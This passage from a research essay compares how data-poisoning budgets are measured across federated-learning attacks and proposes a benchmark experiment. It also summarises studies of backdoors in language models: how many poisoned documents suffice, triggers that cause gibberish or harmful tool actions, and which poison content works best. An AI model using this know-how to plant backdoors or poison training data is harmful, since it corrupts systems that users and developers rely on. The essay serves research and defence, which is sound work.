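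The results can't be ranked because the studies measured different things. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a targeted attack that always succeeds on its one target image lowers overall accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points and would look harmless by that measure. The false updates lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. If the additional errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, they would raise the chance that a random target is classified as a particular poison class by only about 0.4 points, so the attack success rate would make the false updates look almost useless.

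A fair comparison requires more than a shared measure. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 for both flipped labels and false updates, but the two attackers also differed in budget, timing and knowledge. The 2.2-point gap between the results therefore includes the effects of those differences as well as the effect of being free to falsify updates.

Comparison is harder still because researchers usually test different attacks against different defences. They test crafted samples against filters that inspect images, and false updates against robust aggregation rules such as Krum.

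### Converting one budget into another

If CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are split evenly among 100 clients, each client holds 500. An attacker could then poison 1% of the images by poisoning all 500 on one client or five on every client. The reported budget would be 1% in both cases if a paper counts images, but 1% in the first case and 100% in the second if it counts clients.

If all the poison is on one client, that client's update comes entirely from poisoned data, and a robust aggregation rule may discard it. Spreading the poison across every client shifts all the updates slightly in the same direction, so there is no outlier to discard. Five images per client is also the more natural equivalent of a gradient-matching experiment, whose poisons all come from one class, because a single client doesn't have 500 dog images to alter. An attacker who wants to send false updates, however,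 would rather control one client completely than five images on each.

The budget also depends on how often the server picks the malicious clients. Suppose one of 1,000 clients (0.1%) is malicious and the server picks 25 per round. The malicious client takes part in 2.5% of the rounds and supplies 4% of the updates in each of those. Its average share over the whole run is still 0.1%, but the poison arrives in bursts between long stretches of clean training. There is a 28% chance that the client misses all of the last 50 rounds, which would give the model time to recover.

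This calculation assumes that the server picks every client with equal probability. Wang and colleagues point out that a phone's availability can depend on the time of day and may be related to the data it holds. A malicious phone that is always available would take part more often than the calculation suggests.

A small share of clients can also hold a large share of the data. In the label-flipping test by Shejwalkar and colleagues, 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 clients was a single client. If that client held 20,000 poisoned samples, the low end of the range they used, it had about 29% of all the samples in the system, so describing the budget as 0.1% is correct but easy to misread.

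### Does the number of poisons matter more than their share?

These conversions all express the budget as a share. In the 2025 study *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues tested whether a share is the right unit for backdoors in language models. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice that amount. In each of the eight setups, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. With three runs per combination, they trained 72 models.

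Each poisoned document consisted of a passage of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200.

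The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Someone who had tested only the smaller model and assumed a fixed percentage would have predicted that the larger one needed about 5,400 documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a language model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger: increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed the number of poisoned samples needed. In another experiment, the attack needed more poisoned samples when batches were densely packed with them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack works only after the model has taken a certain number of training steps on poisoned data. If that also holds in federated learning, the number of rounds a malicious client joins may matter as much as the number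 of samples it holds.

These experiments used fixed text patterns rather than optimised samples. The result may not apply to attacks on a single unaltered target, such as an otter photograph, because each additional clean otter image in the training set helps the model label that photograph correctly.

The image experiments don't show whether the amount of crafted poison is better measured as a percentage of the training set or as a number of samples. When Schwarzschild and colleagues enlarged the training set but kept the poisoned share at 1%, one attack became weaker and another stronger, so a constant percentage didn't mean constant difficulty. But the number of poisoned samples also grew a hundredfold, so the experiment doesn't support using a fixed number either.

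### Tests of the fixed-number result in 2026

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs. The backdoor was meant to make a tool-using model take a harmful action when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked, and no run succeeded with fewer than 750. Their share of the training data affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model usually took the harmful action even without the trigger.

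The number of poisoned documents required may be much higher for complex behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining data of a model with 4 billion parameters so that it would run a harmful command when it encountered a trigger. They then trained the model on clean data in three further stages. The model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of the test prompts when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned, and on 1.4% of the prompts when 0.0005% of the tokens, or 2,500 documents, were poisoned.

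This is some evidence that 250 documents would not be enough for such an attack, but it doesn't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters, because the corpus always had 100 billion tokens and both fell together. Each of these budgets also had only one run. An intermediate budget of 0.01% did worse than the smallest one, at 0.8%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise.

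The number of documents isn't a consistent unit either. At 0.0005%, Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens in total, or 200 each. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments contained about 420,000 in total. Hu and colleagues therefore used ten times as many documents but only about a fifth more tokens.

The content of poisoned documents can matter more than their number. Hu and colleagues used a different trigger and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. Their attack reached 92.7% success with documents that stated the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose, but only 3.2% with documents that demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations.

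### When clean data help the attacker

Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When pictures of these four digits carried the patch at test time, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set raised this figure to 60.5%.

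In the original training set, the network could associate the label 7 with either the patch or the shapes of the digits 0 to 4. With the additional clean pictures, the shapes no longer predicted a 7, leaving only the patch as a predictor. The attack became about six times as effective, even though the number of poisons stayed the same and their share of the training set fell.

Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model poisoned to answer in German when a prompt contained the name Michael. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never produced German answers, but adding 100,000 clean examples raised the rate to 72%. When they kept the total at 30,000 examples, the attack worked best with 30% poisoned and failed when all the examples were poisoned.

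The effect depends on a trigger that the clean data lack, so it may not occur in attacks on a single unaltered photograph. But it shows that neither the number nor the share of poisons fully describes the budget for a backdoor. The training method can also matter. In fine-tuning tests in *Pick Your Poison* (2026), doubling the clean data stopped a backdoor when each training step used the whole dataset, but not when each step used a mini-batch.

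### Why a share may suit untargeted attacks

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied poison that makes a language model worse at predicting ordinary text. In the simplest theory, poisoning a share ρ of the data moves the best parameters by about

−ρH⁻¹g,

where H is the Hessian of the clean loss and g is the difference between the average gradients of the poisoned and clean data. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises in proportion to the square of this movement. Doubling the poisoned share should therefore quadruple the damage.

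In the averaging example from the beginning, the error also depends only on the share of poisons if their value is fixed. If the clean numbers average 0 and a share ρ of all numbers are poisons with the value 5, the estimate is 5ρ and its squared error is 25ρ².

In the language-model experiments, the damage also grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues explain this with a more complex theory in which rare but influential samples play a large role. Their experiments compared models trained on the same amount of text, so a larger share also meant a larger amount of poison. The theory therefore supports measuring poison as a share here more than the experiments do.

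Clean data counteract an attack on overall accuracy, but they may not counteract a backdoor and can even strengthen it. An attack on one target sample is probably in between, because the effect of clean data depends on the target. A comparison should therefore report the number of poisons and the amount of clean data separately, and vary one while keeping the other constant.

### Equal access or realistic access?

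One way to compare attacks is to give every attacker the same opportunities. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* does this in its experiments with poisoned images and false gradients. Any remaining difference between the two attacks should come from the limits on what images can do, or from the attacker's failure to find the most effective images.

The equal-access experiment is well suited to measuring what poisoned data can achieve, but less suited to measuring risk, because it requires a data poisoner who can see the global model and act repeatedly. Shejwalkar and colleagues classify attackers by whether they falsify data or updates, whether they see the global model and whether they can act repeatedly. They consider this particular attacker unrealistic when the clients are phones, because someone with that much access could send false updates instead.

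The other way is to give each attacker the access they could realistically obtain. This comes closer to measuring risk, but the outcome depends on disputed estimates. Shejwalkar and colleagues, for example, use surveys and discussions with experts, not observed attacks, to set their limits on the share of malicious clients. For companies, researchers disagree even about whether false updates are a realistic threat.

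An attacker's access to training data also depends on the victim. Graf and colleagues note that an attacker may more easily supply a large share of the web text in a language with little online content. Developers who publish their data sources and filtering tools also make it easier for an attacker to plan around them. A single estimate of what an outsider can poison would therefore be misleading for many models.

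Researchers can compare attacks without settling these disputes by reporting a *break-even ratio*, the number of clients with poisoned data that achieve the same effect as one client sending false updates. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attack did as well when 1% of clients sent scaled updates as when 20% had poisoned data, a ratio of 20. In their word-prediction experiment, the ratio was about 50 or 250, depending on which of the paper's two figures is correct.

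If breaking into a phone costs ten times as much as poisoning its data, false updates are cheaper in both experiments. If it costs 100 times as much, poisoned data are cheaper in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and which attack is cheaper in the word-prediction experiment depends on the disputed figure. Readers can apply their own cost estimates to the same experiments. These ratios apply only to those backdoors under a plain mean, so they can't replace a test on single target samples.

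### A possible experiment

A fair test could use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, for which many results on crafted samples already exist. The researchers would divide the training images at random among 100 clients, and the server would pick ten clients per round. Every attacker would try to make the model assign the same target samples to the same poison classes. The table lists six attackers, and comparing their results would separate the effects of timing, data limits and update size.

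| Attacker | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| A: crafts images once, using surrogate models | Starting point for crafted samples |
| B: crafts new images from the current model each time the server picks a malicious client | B against A: the value of seeing the model and acting repeatedly |
| C: flips labels once, using surrogate models | C against A: labels compared with image content |
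| D: chooses new label flips from the current model each time the server picks a malicious client | D against C: the value of seeing the model and acting repeatedly |
| E: sends false updates no longer than a typical honest update | E against B and D: the value of not having to use data |
| F: sends false updates of any length | F against E: the value of scaling |

Attackers A, C and F are closest to those in the existing literature, and the others are intermediate cases. If F did much better than E, while E did about as well as B, the main advantage of false updates would be their size. A server could then remove most of that advantage with norm bounding.

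The test should include 100 randomly chosen targets, plus groups of easy and hard ones, because success varies widely between photographs. The researchers would choose the easy and hard groups using clean models trained in the same federated system. They would exclude any target that a clean model already assigns to the poison class. An attempt would count as successful only if the final model, after a fixed number of rounds, assigned the target to the poison class. The researchers would also measure overall accuracy to check that other predictions stayed the same.

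Each attack should be tested against the plain mean, norm bounding, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, by an attacker who knows which aggregation rule the server uses. Each rule should also be tested without an attack, especially if the clients hold different kinds of data, because a reader could otherwise mistake harm from the defence for harm from the attack. In a CIFAR-10 comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues with such clients, accuracy without an attack was 86.6% under the plain mean and 46.9% under Krum.

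The researchers should also test both with and without someone checking the data, because testing only one condition would favour one kind of poisoning. When no one checks the data, attackers A and B should be free to exceed the perturbation bound.

Suitable budgets would be 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 malicious clients. The results for each budget should include the number of poisoned samples, their share of all data and the number of rounds in which a malicious client took part. Repeating part of the experiment with the same number of poisoned samples but half as many clean images per client would help show whether the number of poisoned samples or their share of the data matters more.

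Testing six attackers at five budgets against four aggregation rules, with 100 random targets for each combination, requires 12,000 training runs, not counting repetitions or additional conditions. This is a lot of computation, though Xu and colleagues trained 72,000 networks for their main test. A smaller version could begin with only two of the aggregation rules, the plain mean and norm bounding, which would halve the number of runs.

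The main result would be a curve for each attacker showing how the success rate rises with the number of malicious clients. Suppose attacker F reaches 50% with two clients and attacker A needs 20. The break-even ratio at that success rate is ten, meaning that, before fixed costs, the two attacks cost the same if breaking into a client costs ten times as much as poisoning its data. The researchers could show which attack is cheaper at ratios of 1, 10 and 100 after adding fixed costs, such as computing the poisons or writing malicious software.
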